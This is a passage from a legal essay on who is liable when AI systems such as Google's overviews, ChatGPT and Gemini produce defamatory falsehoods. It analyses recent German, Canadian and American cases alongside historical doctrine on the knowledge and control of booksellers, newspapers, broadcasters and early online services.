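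In 2013 the Federal Court held that autocomplete suggestions were Google's own content, but that Google was normally liable for them only once it knew of the problem. The Munich court thought an overview went well beyond autocomplete because it answers a question rather than suggesting one. It considered whether Google's duty to check should begin with a complaint, but the publishers had complained.

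Google won on two points. The court refused to forbid the claim that the publisher sold subscriptions and collected debts by dubious means, because neither overview contained it. At most, readers might have drawn that conclusion themselves. The court also allowed the claim that the publisher worked with a debt collector. That claim was not damaging enough for Google to have to prove it, and the publisher had not shown it to be false.

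Schneier and Sanders quote the court's remark that the summaries were above all an expression of Google's business activities as part of the reason it held Google responsible. But the remark comes from a later step, where the judges weighed the publisher's reputation against Google's freedom of speech. They reasoned that the summaries deserved less protection as opinion because an algorithm had produced them and they did not express anybody's conviction. The words thus counted as Google's for the purpose of liability, but Google had a weaker claim to free speech in them than a columnist would. This is consistent if free speech exists mainly to protect people expressing their own views.

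### The Berlin judgment

Four days later LG Berlin II reached nearly the opposite view of the same software. A distributor of branded perfumes had asked Google's two AI tools for a list of *Duftzwillinge*, cheaper scents that imitate well-known ones. The tools named imitations of its brands and linked to the sellers. The court rejected the distributor's claims that Google was using its trade marks and competing unfairly.

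Under EU law, someone can infringe a trade mark only if they use it in their own commercial communication and have some control over that use. The judges found that Google met neither condition. They held that a reasonably attentive user sees a new format for search results and does not expect Google to write the content, even if the text does not expressly mention its sources. They found no control because the answer depended on which third-party pages matched the query, and nothing suggested that Google favoured its advertisers. The competition claim failed because a perfume distributor and a search engine are not competitors, and any help the tools gave the imitators was a side effect.

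*When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), by the law firm SKW Schwarz, finds essentially the same core question in both cases, namely when a platform must treat an AI feature's output as its own statement. But the courts applied different tests to materially different facts. The perfume company objected to its brand names appearing, whatever the source, and did not claim that the tools had invented anything. The imitators existed and had advertised their products, so the company could sue them, whereas the Munich publisher had nobody else to sue. A court could follow both rulings by holding Google responsible for claims its software invents and leaving brand owners to pursue the sellers.

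The two courts' reasoning still conflicts over which kind of influence makes words one's own. The Munich judges held that only Google had influence over the algorithms, while the Berlin judges held that Google did not steer the content. Both findings can be right, because Google designs the system but does not choose what it writes about a particular perfume. The Berlin answer is reasonable for trade marks, since the law asks whether a company is advertising. For libel it would have the strange result that a company could reduce its liability by supervising its software less.

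Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an article by a law firm, leans towards Berlin. It argues that search engines have always ranked and organised information automatically, that AI summaries depend on outside sources and the user's prompt, and that publisher-style liability would push companies to suppress too much. The concern about suppression is serious, since a company that must answer for every summary of a complaint about a business may stop summarising complaints. The argument about outside sources is weaker, because journalists depend on them too. The article also cites the EU's code on marking AI content, which does not treat everything a model writes as the AI company's own words. That code covers labels and watermarks, so it is weak evidence about libel.

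Google announced an appeal against the Munich ruling, which was not yet final (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). As of early December 2026, no decision on that appeal was known, nor was any appeal in the Berlin case. Both were interim proceedings, which under German procedure end at the higher regional courts, so neither can reach the Federal Court of Justice in that form.

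The higher regional court in Hamm found a similar responsibility under unfair competition law on May 12, 2026 and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court, according to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* He also lists a Frankfurt decision that accepted such liability in principle and a Hamburg order over a chatbot's fabrication, both from September 2025. He sees the German courts converging, but that conclusion is too strong given the Berlin ruling, which he does not discuss.

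### The airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. He asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives, and it told him he could claim the reduction within 90 days after buying his ticket. The chatbot also linked to a page with the airline's rules, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund. It argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

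In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) the tribunal called this a remarkable submission. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also said that Moffatt could have read the correct rule on the linked page, much as Google later told the Munich court that users could check. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was accurate and another was not. It awarded Moffatt about $650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

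Schneier and Sanders conclude from the case that AI agents act for whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them as it would human staff. The decision gives them some support, but small-claims rulings do not bind other courts. Moffatt also won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation, because the airline had failed to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate. The tribunal did not hold that a company is liable for what its chatbot says however careful it has been. It also did not know how the chatbot worked. Moffatt used it shortly before ChatGPT came out, and it may have been much simpler than today's assistants.

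The case is nonetheless a clearer example of deployer liability than the Google rulings. Moffatt was dealing with Air Canada, which had put the chatbot on its site to answer customers on its behalf. The software's developer was not a party, and a passenger would have had no reason to know its name. Any claim the airline had against its supplier would have depended on their contract.

### When the user publishes

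A user does not defame anybody by reading and believing a false AI answer. The UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) makes this point about customers who cancelled their contracts with Wolf River, a Minnesota solar company, after reading false AI output about it. On the same reasoning, the Sipekne'katik First Nation did not defame MacIsaac by cancelling his concert. If it had told its members that he was a convicted sex offender, it would have repeated the libel and needed a defence of its own.

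Frederick Riehl, a journalist, did not believe the false answer ChatGPT gave when he asked it to summarise a lawsuit. It described the radio host Mark Walters as a defendant accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in a Georgia court in May 2025. ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could not open the document, he had the real complaint, and he established within about ninety minutes that the answer was false, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The court also gave weight to OpenAI's general warnings about inaccuracy. The Georgia and Munich rulings differ less than they appear to, because the Georgia judge had evidence about one well-informed reader, while the Munich judges were considering the general public.

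Riehl never passed the answer on. Another law firm, Benesch, considers it unsettled who has published a libel that a chatbot writes only because one user asked. It lists the platform, the user and nobody as possible answers. The user is the least convincing answer while the text stays on the user's own screen, because libel requires communication to somebody else, but this objection no longer applies once the user posts the text.

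In an example from Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, a reporter asks an AI system about a college football player, and it says that the player was arrested for drunk driving and credibly accused of cheating. The reporter prints this without checking, but it is true only of another player with the same name. The player he wrote about sues the reporter, the newspaper and the AI platform. The reporter has a weak defense under the common-law rules. If he presented the claims as his own findings, he adopted them, and if he wrote "according to ChatGPT", he repeated them, which courts have not accepted as an excuse since 1829.

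In the United States, the fault requirement can still protect the reporter. If the player counts as a public figure, he must prove actual malice, and lawyers quoted by The Daily Record (2025) expect that to be difficult when the reporter relied on an AI and nothing looked wrong. That protection should weaken as the public learns how often these systems err. A reporter who knows that his tool regularly confuses people with the same name, and prints its accusation of a crime unchecked, is beginning to look reckless.

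Court rulings on such a user are hard to find. *When AI defames, is a human to blame?* (Satterfield, 2026) describes a defamation case involving a University of Tennessee coach that is testing AI-generated content, but the case offers no precedent so far. Some incidents never reach a court. In 2023 a group of Australian academics sent a parliamentary inquiry a submission containing false allegations against large accounting firms, which one of the academics had taken from Google's chatbot Bard. The group apologised, and parliamentary privilege protected them from a libel suit.

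Without such protection, a court would probably treat the matter like any other careless post. In *Ronald Austin v. Angela Kay Plese*, a Tennessee Court of Appeals case that did not involve AI, a woman had written on Facebook that her neighbour had a Texas conviction for deadly conduct with a gun. The neighbour had pleaded guilty to an offence called "deadly conduct" as part of a drunk-driving case, but there was no gun. An AI summary could easily make the same mistake, and a person who posted it would face the same kind of suit.

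The AI Act's exemption from labelling gives some users a reason to adopt AI text openly. A news site that uses the exemption by reviewing the text and taking editorial responsibility for it will find it hard to argue later that the words were the machine's.

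## Knowledge: what a seller, an editor or a company must know

A bookseller who sells a libel helps to spread it, even if he did not write, edit or endorse it. Since the eighteenth century, English and American judges have mostly decided whether such a seller is liable by asking what he knew about the text. They later asked the same question about newspaper owners and editors, and American judges now ask it about AI companies.

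Knowledge of a libel can be general or specific. A bookseller with 5,000 titles has general knowledge that a few of them probably defame somebody. He gains specific knowledge when he learns that page 40 of one biography falsely accuses a living man of theft. Lawyers also distinguish actual knowledge, which is what he knew, from constructive knowledge, which is what a careful person in his position would have found out. If somebody writes to him about page 40 and he leaves the letter unopened, he has constructive but not actual knowledge of that specific libel.

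### The seller's defence

In 1664 Chief Justice Hyde dismissed a bookseller's plea that the trade did not read its stock. The King's Bench was a little more open to pleas of ignorance in *R v Almon* (1770). A servant in John Almon's Piccadilly shop had sold a magazine that reprinted a letter attacking George III by Junius, an anonymous political writer. Almon's lawyers argued that he had known nothing about the sale. The court held that a sale by a servant in the master's shop was prima facie evidence that the master had ordered it, meaning evidence that is sufficient unless rebutted. Shop assistants normally sell what their employer wants sold, and the employer is best placed to prove an exception. Almon could in principle have rebutted the presumption, but he failed to and paid a fine of ten marks.

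The presumption became very hard for newspaper owners to rebut. In 1799 a jury convicted John Walter, the owner of *The Times*, although he lived in the country and his son ran the paper without him. Lord Tenterden explained the rule in a case of 1829: an owner who takes the profits and chooses the manager has in effect caused the publication of whatever the paper prints. On that reasoning, the owner is responsible whether or not he knew what the paper was printing.

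Section 7 of the *Libel Act 1843* created a new defence in criminal trials. A defendant on trial for somebody else's act could prove that the publication took place without his "Authority, Consent, or Knowledge" and did not result from any lack of care on his part. The owners of a Portsmouth newspaper relied on the section in *R v Holbrook* (1877), after their editor had printed a libel without their knowledge. Two of the three judges who reviewed their conviction held that authority to run a newspaper did not include authority to commit a crime with it, and ordered a new trial. After *Holbrook*, an owner could not be convicted merely because he knew that an editor might one day print a libel. In the Act's current text, section 7 applies only to blasphemous libel in Northern Ireland.

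Civil judges worked out a similar rule case by case. In *Day v Bream* (1837), the porter of a coach office had delivered parcels of libellous handbills in Marlborough. The judge said the porter was answerable on the face of it because he had put the libel into circulation, so he had to show that he did not know what was in the parcels. If the jury believed him, they should find in his favour.

The Court of Appeal applied the same idea to newspaper sellers in *Emmens v Pottle* (1885). The jury had found that the sellers did not know of the libel, that their ignorance was not due to negligence, and that they had no reason to think the paper was likely to contain one. Lord Esher thought it would be unreasonable and unjust to make them liable, since they had not composed, written or printed the libel and "only disseminated that which contained" it. Lord Justice Bowen compared them to a carrier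 who has no reason to think a package dangerous. Lawyers call this defence innocent dissemination, and the seller has to prove all three points.

The last of those findings concerns a kind of knowledge between general and specific. Everybody knows that newspapers sometimes libel people, and the court did not hold that against the sellers. But a vendor who knew that a particular paper regularly printed scandal could not use the defence, even if he had never seen the libellous paragraph.

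Mudie's Select Library, a large commercial lending library in London, defended a libel claim in 1900 by arguing that it had not known of the libel, and lost. It had stocked a book about the colonial governor Emin Pasha that libelled a man named Vizetelly. The publisher had asked for copies back through notices in two periodicals that Mudie's took, but nobody there noticed, and the library went on lending the book and selling off spare copies. One of its directors testified that it employed nobody to read books for libels, because it was cheaper to run the occasional risk of a lawsuit. The jury awarded Vizetelly £100, and the Court of Appeal upheld the verdict in *Vizetelly v Mudie's Select Library*. The judges thought the jury was entitled to find that the library would have known of the libel if it had run its business carefully.

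Parliament later put a version of the defence into the Defamation Act 1996, but barred the author, editor and commercial publisher of a statement from using it. An AI company could not use it either if it counts as the author of its system's answers, as the Munich court held Google did for its overviews.

### Why the bookshop must not be empty

The English judges were mainly concerned with fairness to the seller, but in *Smith v California* (1959) the US Supreme Court was more concerned about his customers. A Los Angeles ordinance made it an offence to keep an obscene book in a bookshop, whether or not the shopkeeper knew what was in it, and a court had sentenced Eleazar Smith to jail for stocking a novel called *Sweeter Than Life*. Justice Brennan reasoned that a seller who is liable for every book will stock only the books he has inspected. Because no seller has time to inspect many, the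 public would lose lawful books, which the city had no power to ban, along with the obscene ones.

California pointed out that the law already punished grocers for selling bad food, even if they did not know it was bad. Brennan replied that a grocer's excessive caution does not deprive the public of a constitutional right. The Court reversed the conviction but did not decide how much a bookseller must know. It added, as Hyde had told his juries in 1664, that a prosecutor need not find a witness who saw the seller reading the book, since a jury could infer his knowledge from the circumstances.

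The fairness argument for excusing a newsvendor is weak when applied to a company with OpenAI's or Google's income, but Brennan's argument applies to sellers of any size. A company that had to pay for every false answer might refuse to answer questions about named people, and its users would then lose accurate answers about politicians and doctors.

### *New York Times v Sullivan*

Brennan applied the same reasoning to newspapers in *New York Times v Sullivan* (1964). Supporters of Martin Luther King had paid for a full-page advertisement about the treatment of Black protesters in the South. It contained several mistakes, including the claim that the police in Montgomery, Alabama, had arrested King seven times, when they had arrested him four times. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner who supervised the police, sued, although the advertisement did not name him. An Alabama jury awarded him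 $500,000.

The Supreme Court overturned the award. Brennan reasoned that people who argue about public affairs will make some mistakes. If the law made them guarantee every fact, they would also hold back true statements, because they might doubt that they could prove them or afford the trial. A public official therefore has to prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The Court later extended this rule to public figures. In 1968 it explained that a publisher is reckless only if it had serious doubts about the truth, so failing to check is not enough by itself.

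Sullivan could point out that the newspaper's own files contained news stories that contradicted the advertisement, and that nobody had looked at them. The Court held that the files did not prove that the *Times* knew of the mistakes. The necessary state of mind had to be "brought home" to the people in the organisation who were responsible for publishing the advertisement, and they had relied on the good reputation of its sponsors. Their failure to check was at most negligence. For this purpose, then, a company does not know something just because the information is in its files.

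In English law, a distributor can defend itself by proving ignorance, but an author cannot. Since 1964, public figures suing in the United States have had to prove what the defendant knew, even when the defendant is the author. An American AI company can therefore argue about what it knew even if a court treats its system's words as its own.

### *Walters v OpenAI*

Frederick Riehl, the journalist who received ChatGPT's false claim about Mark Walters, edited a website about guns and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, which had brought the lawsuit he wanted summarised. He first pasted in sections of the complaint, which ChatGPT summarised accurately. He then supplied only a web link, and ChatGPT invented a summary after two more attempts. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), which approves of the ruling, reports these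 details. When Riehl asked for news reports, ChatGPT gave its knowledge cutoff as September 2021, well before the lawsuit was filed.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025, on three independent grounds:

1. **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the text as stating actual facts, given the warnings and what he already knew about ChatGPT.
2. **Fault.** Walters proved neither negligence nor actual malice. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called its efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading". Judge Cason treated Walters as a public figure, and found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer Riehl received would probably be false.
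3. **Damages.** Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss. He had not asked for a retraction, which ruled out punitive damages, and he could not have presumed damages, which courts award without proof of loss, because he had not shown actual malice on a matter of public concern.

The first ground depends heavily on Riehl. Inforrm, a British blog on media law, suggests that the judge's assumption about readers will be harder to defend as people trust AI systems more. It adds that an English court might have reached the same result for a different reason, because a claimant in England must show serious harm to reputation, and a statement read by one person who does not believe it is unlikely to cause such harm.

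Walters's main argument on fault was that OpenAI had been careless to release a system it knew would invent things. The ABA Journal reported that his lawyer appealed to what "a prudent man" would do. Judge Cason answered that no case had held a publisher negligent merely because it knew it could make a mistake. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a blog post by the law professor Eric Goldman, quotes passages in which she wrote that such a rule would amount to strict liability, because OpenAI could not run a large language model at all, "no matter the care it took", without paying for every mistake.

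Judge Cason's answer to Walters's argument is a good one. Newspapers also know that they will print errors, and nobody calls it negligent to start one. Mudie's knew that a library that doesn't read its books will sometimes lend a libel, but it lost because it missed a particular warning it should have seen. Her answer does not cover a claimant who can name a reasonable precaution the company left out, such as a check that stops the system from summarising a document it has failed to open. Negligence law has always allowed such claims, and Walters lost partly because he brought no evidence to support one.

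The ruling on actual malice is narrower than it sounds. OpenAI had argued that nobody there "was even aware of the output before Riehl saw it", according to an earlier AEI article. Judge Cason agreed that only awareness of the probable falsity of "the specific challenged output itself" would count as actual malice. A company whose tool gets one answer in ten wrong knows that any given answer is probably right, so that general error rate cannot amount to actual malice. But the rate may be far higher for some questions, and the company may know which ones. Similarly, an English newsvendor lost his defence if he knew that a particular paper tended to print libels.

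The Technology Law and Policy Clinic at New York University had warned the court against the extreme positions on both sides in a brief supporting neither party, Musser, Wang and Karr's *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic* (2024). In *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You’re a Criminal. Can You Sue?*, NYU's Engelberg Center objected that if the law required awareness in real time, people would have no remedy even when a company knew its tool kept making the same false accusation. It added that if awareness of hallucinations in general counted as negligence, it would be practically impossible to offer such tools. Judge Cason avoided the second problem, but her wording on actual malice comes close to the first. Walters's facts did not raise that problem, because he had never complained to OpenAI before Riehl got his answer.

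AEI thinks the outcome encourages AI companies to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to check the output. Goldman is less sure about the warnings. He notes that a standard disclaimer would end lawsuits of this kind if it were enough to defeat a libel claim. He also points out that when a judge measures a company's care against industry practice, OpenAI largely sets its own standard.

### *Starbuck v Google*

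Unlike Walters, Robert Starbuck made a series of complaints that began before the answers over which he sued Google. The following account comes from his legal complaint, which Judge Adams had to treat as true when deciding whether to dismiss the case.

After Google's chatbot Bard linked him to a white supremacist, Starbuck first complained in December 2023, in a post on X that tagged Google, its chief executive and a chief scientist. A Google employee contacted him the same day. He posted again in February 2024. Two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help him without success and had resigned. In the meantime Google had merged Bard into its newer system, Gemini. On July 31 and August 12, 2025, Starbuck sent written complaints that reached Google's legal department.

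Starbuck sued over 22 answers dated between August 14 and October 17, 2025, all after the letters. Several contained accusations of sexual assault, in some cases of a minor. Others contained claims that he had a criminal record, had taken part in the attack on the Capitol or had falsely claimed military service, or mentioned an ex-wife who did not exist. The last contained a claim that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Starbuck alleged that the tools' sources were also made up. Google did not argue that any of this was true.

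Google asked the court to dismiss the case partly because Starbuck had not alleged facts that showed actual malice. Judge Adams refused, for several reasons:

- Delaware requires only that a claim be reasonably conceivable at this stage, and a plaintiff may allege malice in general terms. He will need clear and convincing evidence of it later.
- The letters might have identified the same 22 claims and reached the people who police the system's answers, who might then have done nothing. The court had not seen the letters, but neither side had produced them.
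- The posts on X concerned other false claims and an earlier chatbot, but Bard had become part of Gemini, and no binding precedent made the posts worthless as evidence.
- Google relied on its warnings to users, but the court had no evidence of what they said or who had seen them. In *Walters* the judge ruled after both sides had gathered evidence.

The weakest support for the claim came from the chatbot. Starbuck alleged that Google's AI had produced an admission of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google argued that manipulative prompts had produced the admission. The judge called the theory sensational but would not rule out, before any evidence, that the system could examine its own programming. Claims Journal (2026) lists this among the questions the judge left for later. The admission is poor evidence because a language model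 generates a confession the same way it generates a false claim that someone was convicted of a crime, and people can often prompt a model into agreeing with an accusation.

The judge did not find Google liable or any of the allegations true. She applied a standard of possibility, which is lower than the one federal courts apply. Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a conversation with the law professor Eugene Volokh, describes Delaware's pleading rules as unusually permissive. The case could still end as *Walters* did once both sides have produced their evidence. But the ruling establishes, in one state's trial court, that an ignored complaint can support an allegation of actual malice over an answer that nobody at the company had read.

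By November 2025, at least six American libel suits had been filed over AI output, and in many of them the plaintiffs also alleged that the false claims continued after the companies learned of them, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025). Google said it had acted quickly to fix the problem affecting Wolf River, the Minnesota solar company. But PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that a Google search for a complaint about the company still produced a false result on November 11, eight months after Wolf River sued. If the courts treat Wolf River as a private plaintiff, it will probably need to prove only negligence, so a slow or partial correction would help its case more than Starbuck's.

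### Whose mind counts when nobody reads the answer

*Sullivan* requires a plaintiff to show that the people responsible for publication had the guilty state of mind. At a newspaper, those people can be identified and have usually read the article. No employee reads an AI answer before it reaches the user, so a court has to decide whose knowledge to examine.

OpenAI's argument in *Walters* implies that the knowledge requirement is met only if a person at the company knew about the particular answer. This follows the words of *Sullivan* closely. It also fits the purpose of the rule, because a company afraid of unpredictable verdicts would withhold true statements about public figures. But a company would then gain protection by reading less of what its system produces. The 1964 rule excused editors who made honest mistakes, whereas a process without an editor has no one whose mistake could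 be excused.

A court could also look at what the people who built the system knew. Singapore's Court of Appeal did roughly this in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over trades that computer programs had made on a cryptocurrency exchange at about 250 times the market price. The outcome depended on whether the winning side had known that the other was trading by mistake, and no human had been watching. The majority examined what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place, and upheld the trades. They stressed that the program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same result. The engineers of a language model did not write a rule that led to the sentence about Walters, so examining what they knew reveals little beyond a general awareness that the model makes mistakes.

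Lord Mance, who dissented, asked instead what a reasonable trader would have realised on learning of the trades. For an AI answer, the equivalent question would be what an honest employee would have thought on reading it. In *Walters*, OpenAI's expert testified that the exchange with Riehl contained "clear warnings, contradictions and other red flags". The result under Lord Mance's test would be odd, because the warnings that helped OpenAI on the question of meaning would also have shown an employee that ChatGPT had invented its summary, since it had just said that it could not open the document. The test makes a company responsible for what it would have seen if it had looked. This is a form of constructive knowledge, which suits negligence claims by private people better than claims that require actual malice.

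A court could also look for the knowledge in the model. Gemini might answer correctly when asked whether Starbuck has a criminal record, then invent one in reply to a different question. But the correct answer would be much like the news stories in the files of the *Times*, which the Supreme Court did not count as knowledge. Lawmakers may someday give AI systems their own legal identity. Claims Journal reports that in July 2026 Delaware officials proposed a new legal entity, the AIC, that would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. That would create another defendant, but it would not settle what it means for software to doubt a statement.

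The most promising answer starts with the people who receive complaints. Judge Adams declined to assume that Google's legal department was outside the group responsible for the answers, because running such a system is "certainly a team effort". Someone who reads a complaint, can act on it or pass it on, and does nothing is much like an editor who reprints a story after learning that it is false.

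This works only if courts define specific knowledge sensibly. Every copy of a newspaper carries the same sentence, so an editor who knows about one copy knows about them all. An AI system writes a new text for each user, and nobody can know "the specific challenged output" before it exists. The accusation is a better unit than the output. Suppose that engineers look into a complaint and find that the model repeats the accusation with probability $q$ each time somebody asks about the man. If the answers are independent, the chance that at least one of the next $n$ people will see it is

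$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If $q$ is one in fifty and 200 people ask, the chance that at least one of them will get the accusation is 98%. The company cannot predict which user will get it, but it knows almost as surely as the editor does that the accusation will be published again.

Some complaints are more specific than others. In posts on X, Starbuck told Google that its AI tools were making false claims about him. This gave Google some reason to expect more false claims, but the posts did not identify the ones made in 2025. His letters may have identified them. The outcome of the case could therefore depend on what he wrote in the letters, who read them and what that person was able to change.

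A company could exploit a knowledge requirement by arranging for nobody to read complaints. American law partly addresses this through the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats a person as knowing a fact if he believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The Supreme Court set out that test in 2011 in a patent case about deep fryers. It would cover a company that discarded complaints on purpose, but probably not one that missed them through poor organisation.

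In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes a way for plaintiffs who need prove only negligence to make their case without showing what anyone knew. Courts would borrow the malfunction doctrine from product law, which lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed even if no one can identify the faulty part. He would also extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. A plaintiff could then presumably offer an invented criminal record as evidence of a defect, and the company would have to explain it. That would help people like MacIsaac, who could not know what happened inside Google's system, but not Starbuck, because the constitutional rule for public figures would still apply.

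When the developer and the deployer are separate firms, the one less able to fix a problem may be the one that knows about it. A man whom an airline's chatbot accuses of fraud will complain to the airline, which can block questions about him on its own site. The developer could correct the model for all its customers but may never hear of the complaint. Nothing in *Sullivan* allows a court to treat one company's knowledge as another's. The developer could require its customers to forward complaints, but each one it received would be evidence of what it knew, which gives its lawyers a reason to advise against asking for them.

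## Control: the power to read, refuse or change a message

Control here means the practical and legal power to stop or change a message before it does harm. When an airline's chatbot accuses a man of fraud, his complaint helps only if it reaches a company that can change the answer. Sometimes a company has the equipment to stop a message but no right to use it, as American radio stations found when candidates for office spoke on air.

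Control over a message is separate from both knowledge of its contents and ownership of the machine used to send or write it. A telegraph clerk read every word of a libellous telegram as he keyed it but generally had to send it, while a radio engineer in 1930 could silence a speaker with a switch but might not be listening to the words. IBM owned the typewriters it leased to offices but had no way to stop a customer from typing a libel on one.

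### Telegraph and telephone companies

American courts treated a telegraph company as a publisher because its clerks took part in sending each message. But they also gave it a privilege that usually defeated the claim, since the victim had to prove that the company knew the message was false. In *Lunney v. Prodigy Services Company* (1998), the New York appeal judges thought that victims would rarely, if ever, be able to prove this.

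Telephone companies had even stronger protection from liability. In *Anderson v New York Telephone* (1974), a man had leased equipment that played a recording to anyone who dialled one of two numbers, which he advertised on his weekly radio programme. The recording accused a bishop of misconduct, including fathering illegitimate children. The bishop repeatedly asked the company to act. Its employees dialled the numbers and listened, but the company did nothing. New York's highest court held that the company had published nothing, because caller and listener communicate directly over the line. The court adopted the opinion of a lower-court judge who had compared the company to someone who leases out a typewriter or loudspeakers.

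The company had heard the recording and presumably could have disconnected the line, so the result can't be explained by a lack of knowledge or control. A better explanation appears in *Summit Hotel Co. v. National Broadcasting Co.* (1939), a radio case in which the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania noted that telephone and telegraph companies are public utilities and cannot choose their users. Few people would want them to. A telephone company that was liable for its customers' conversations would have to listen to them.

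A company that sells access to an AI model has little basis for claiming that it lacks control over the messages it transmits, because it chooses its customers and sets rules for them, and its model generates the text.

### Radio stations

On August 11, 1930, the evening before Nebraska's primary election, Richard Wood read a speech over KFAB, a station in Lincoln. He called the state's attorney general, C. A. Sorensen, "an irreligious libertine, a mad man and a fool" and accused him of running a gambling racket. The station had not asked for a copy of the speech. Its announcer was in the studio but paid no attention to the words, and the staff could have cut Wood off instantly. Sorensen sued Wood and the station for $100,000. The trial judge told the jury that a station that honestly took due care was not liable, and the jury awarded Sorensen one dollar from Wood and nothing from KFAB.

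The Nebraska Supreme Court overturned that verdict in *Sorensen v. Wood* (1932). The judges held that a station, like a newspaper, is liable for a libel however careful it was. Their reasons were largely commercial, since radio competed with newspapers for advertising and they saw no reason to favour either. They also rejected KFAB's argument that it was a common carrier like the telegraph. The judges mentioned the switch, but under their rule KFAB would have been liable even if the switch had been broken.

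Because Wood was speaking on behalf of a Senate candidate, KFAB had also relied on a federal law that forbade stations to censor candidates. The court read the ban as covering political opinions but not libel. The trade magazine *Broadcasting* (1932) reported that many stations were responding with rigid rules for political speeches in that year's campaign. The dispute ended in a settlement.

*Summit Hotel* arose from an ad-libbed remark on NBC on June 15, 1935. The entertainer Al Jolson was interviewing a golf champion, who mentioned a job he had once had in Uniontown, Pennsylvania. Jolson replied, "That's a rotten hotel." The line was not in the script NBC had approved, and Jolson had not used it in rehearsal. NBC had leased the airtime to an advertising agency, J. Walter Thompson, which employed and paid Jolson. A jury awarded the hotel $15,000 in damages against NBC.

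The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania reversed the award. Chief Justice Kephart pointed out that a newspaper's staff review, typeset and proofread an article, and that the owner can stop it until the paper reaches the vendor. NBC could do much the same with a script, but nobody could have stopped Jolson in time. In *Sorensen*, by contrast, the station could have asked for the text, and the speech was long enough to interrupt. Kephart thought the closest comparison was to an owner who rents out a hall with loudspeakers installed.

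He concluded that a station that leases out its time is not liable for an interjected remark if it chose the lessee carefully, checked the script and had no reason to expect the remark. If the station's own employee makes the remark, the station is liable. Liability for a lessee's remark therefore depended on the station's decisions before the broadcast. New Jersey also adopted a fault rule. *Libel and Slander* (Perlin, 1949) described a 1948 ruling there that a plaintiff must allege negligence when suing a station over a lessee's prepared statements.

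NBC was helpless partly because of its equipment, although Kephart treated this as a physical fact. Stations later broadcast live phone-in programmes with a delay of a few seconds so that a producer could cut a remark. AI companies face a similar choice, because many chatbots show each word as the model produces it. A service that held back each answer until a checker had read all of it would be slower, but it could refuse to send the answer.

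### When the law removes control

In 1956 A. C. Townley, a candidate for the US Senate in North Dakota, spoke on the station WDAY in reply to two rivals. He accused them and the Farmers Union of conspiring to set up a Communist soviet in the state. WDAY broadcast the speech uncut because federal law required it to give rival candidates equal opportunities and forbade it to censor them. The Farmers Union sued both Townley and the station.

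In *Farmers Union v. WDAY* (1959), Justice Black wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that the ban on censorship covered libel, contrary to the Nebraska ruling, and that the station was therefore immune. He reasoned that a station liable for candidates' libels would probably cut anything faintly objectionable, and that no court could correct its mistakes before the election. He called it "unconscionable" to punish a station for doing what the statute required.

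The union objected that WDAY could have bought insurance or refused airtime to every candidate, which the law allowed. Black answered that nobody knew what insurance would cost, and that refusing everyone would take political debate off the air. Four justices dissented. Justice Frankfurter agreed that WDAY could not have cut the speech, but he thought judges could not set aside state libel law to spare the station hardship unless Congress clearly instructed them to. The legislative history gave him some support, because the Senate had put an express immunity into the original radio bill and a committee had removed it without explanation.

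WDAY's defence, that the law barred it from censoring a candidate's broadcast, does not help AI companies much, since they are generally free to refuse questions about named people. An application builder whose contract forbids it to alter a model's safety settings has a weaker version of this defence, because it chose to sign the contract.

### CompuServe and Prodigy

Online services in the early 1990s could delete almost anything on their computers but could read very little of it. CompuServe, a subscription service, offered more than 150 discussion forums. An outside contractor ran its journalism forum, and another firm supplied the forum with a daily newsletter called *Rumorville*, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991). In 1990 the newsletter allegedly described a rival, Skuttlebut, as a "new start-up scam".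 Subscribers could read each issue as soon as the supplier uploaded it, and CompuServe had no opportunity to review it first.

Judge Leisure ruled for CompuServe without a trial. He compared it to a library with "little or no editorial control" over the works it carried, in a passage that the digital-rights group EFF reprinted in *The CompuServe Case* (1992). Under the bookseller's rule, which he applied, CompuServe would be liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the libel. But the contractor did have control, because it had agreed to review, edit and delete the forum's contents to standards that CompuServe had set. The ruling let CompuServe benefit from having handed that work to another firm.

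In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial court ruled against the online service Prodigy over an anonymous user's posts on its "Money Talk" bulletin board. The posts accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont and its president, Daniel Porush, of fraud. Prodigy had advertised itself as a family service that controlled what appeared on its boards, and had compared itself to a newspaper. Its software screened every post for offensive language, and its "board leaders" could delete posts. Prodigy argued that nobody could read 60,000 messages a day by hand, but Justice Ain held that its "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control" made it a publisher.

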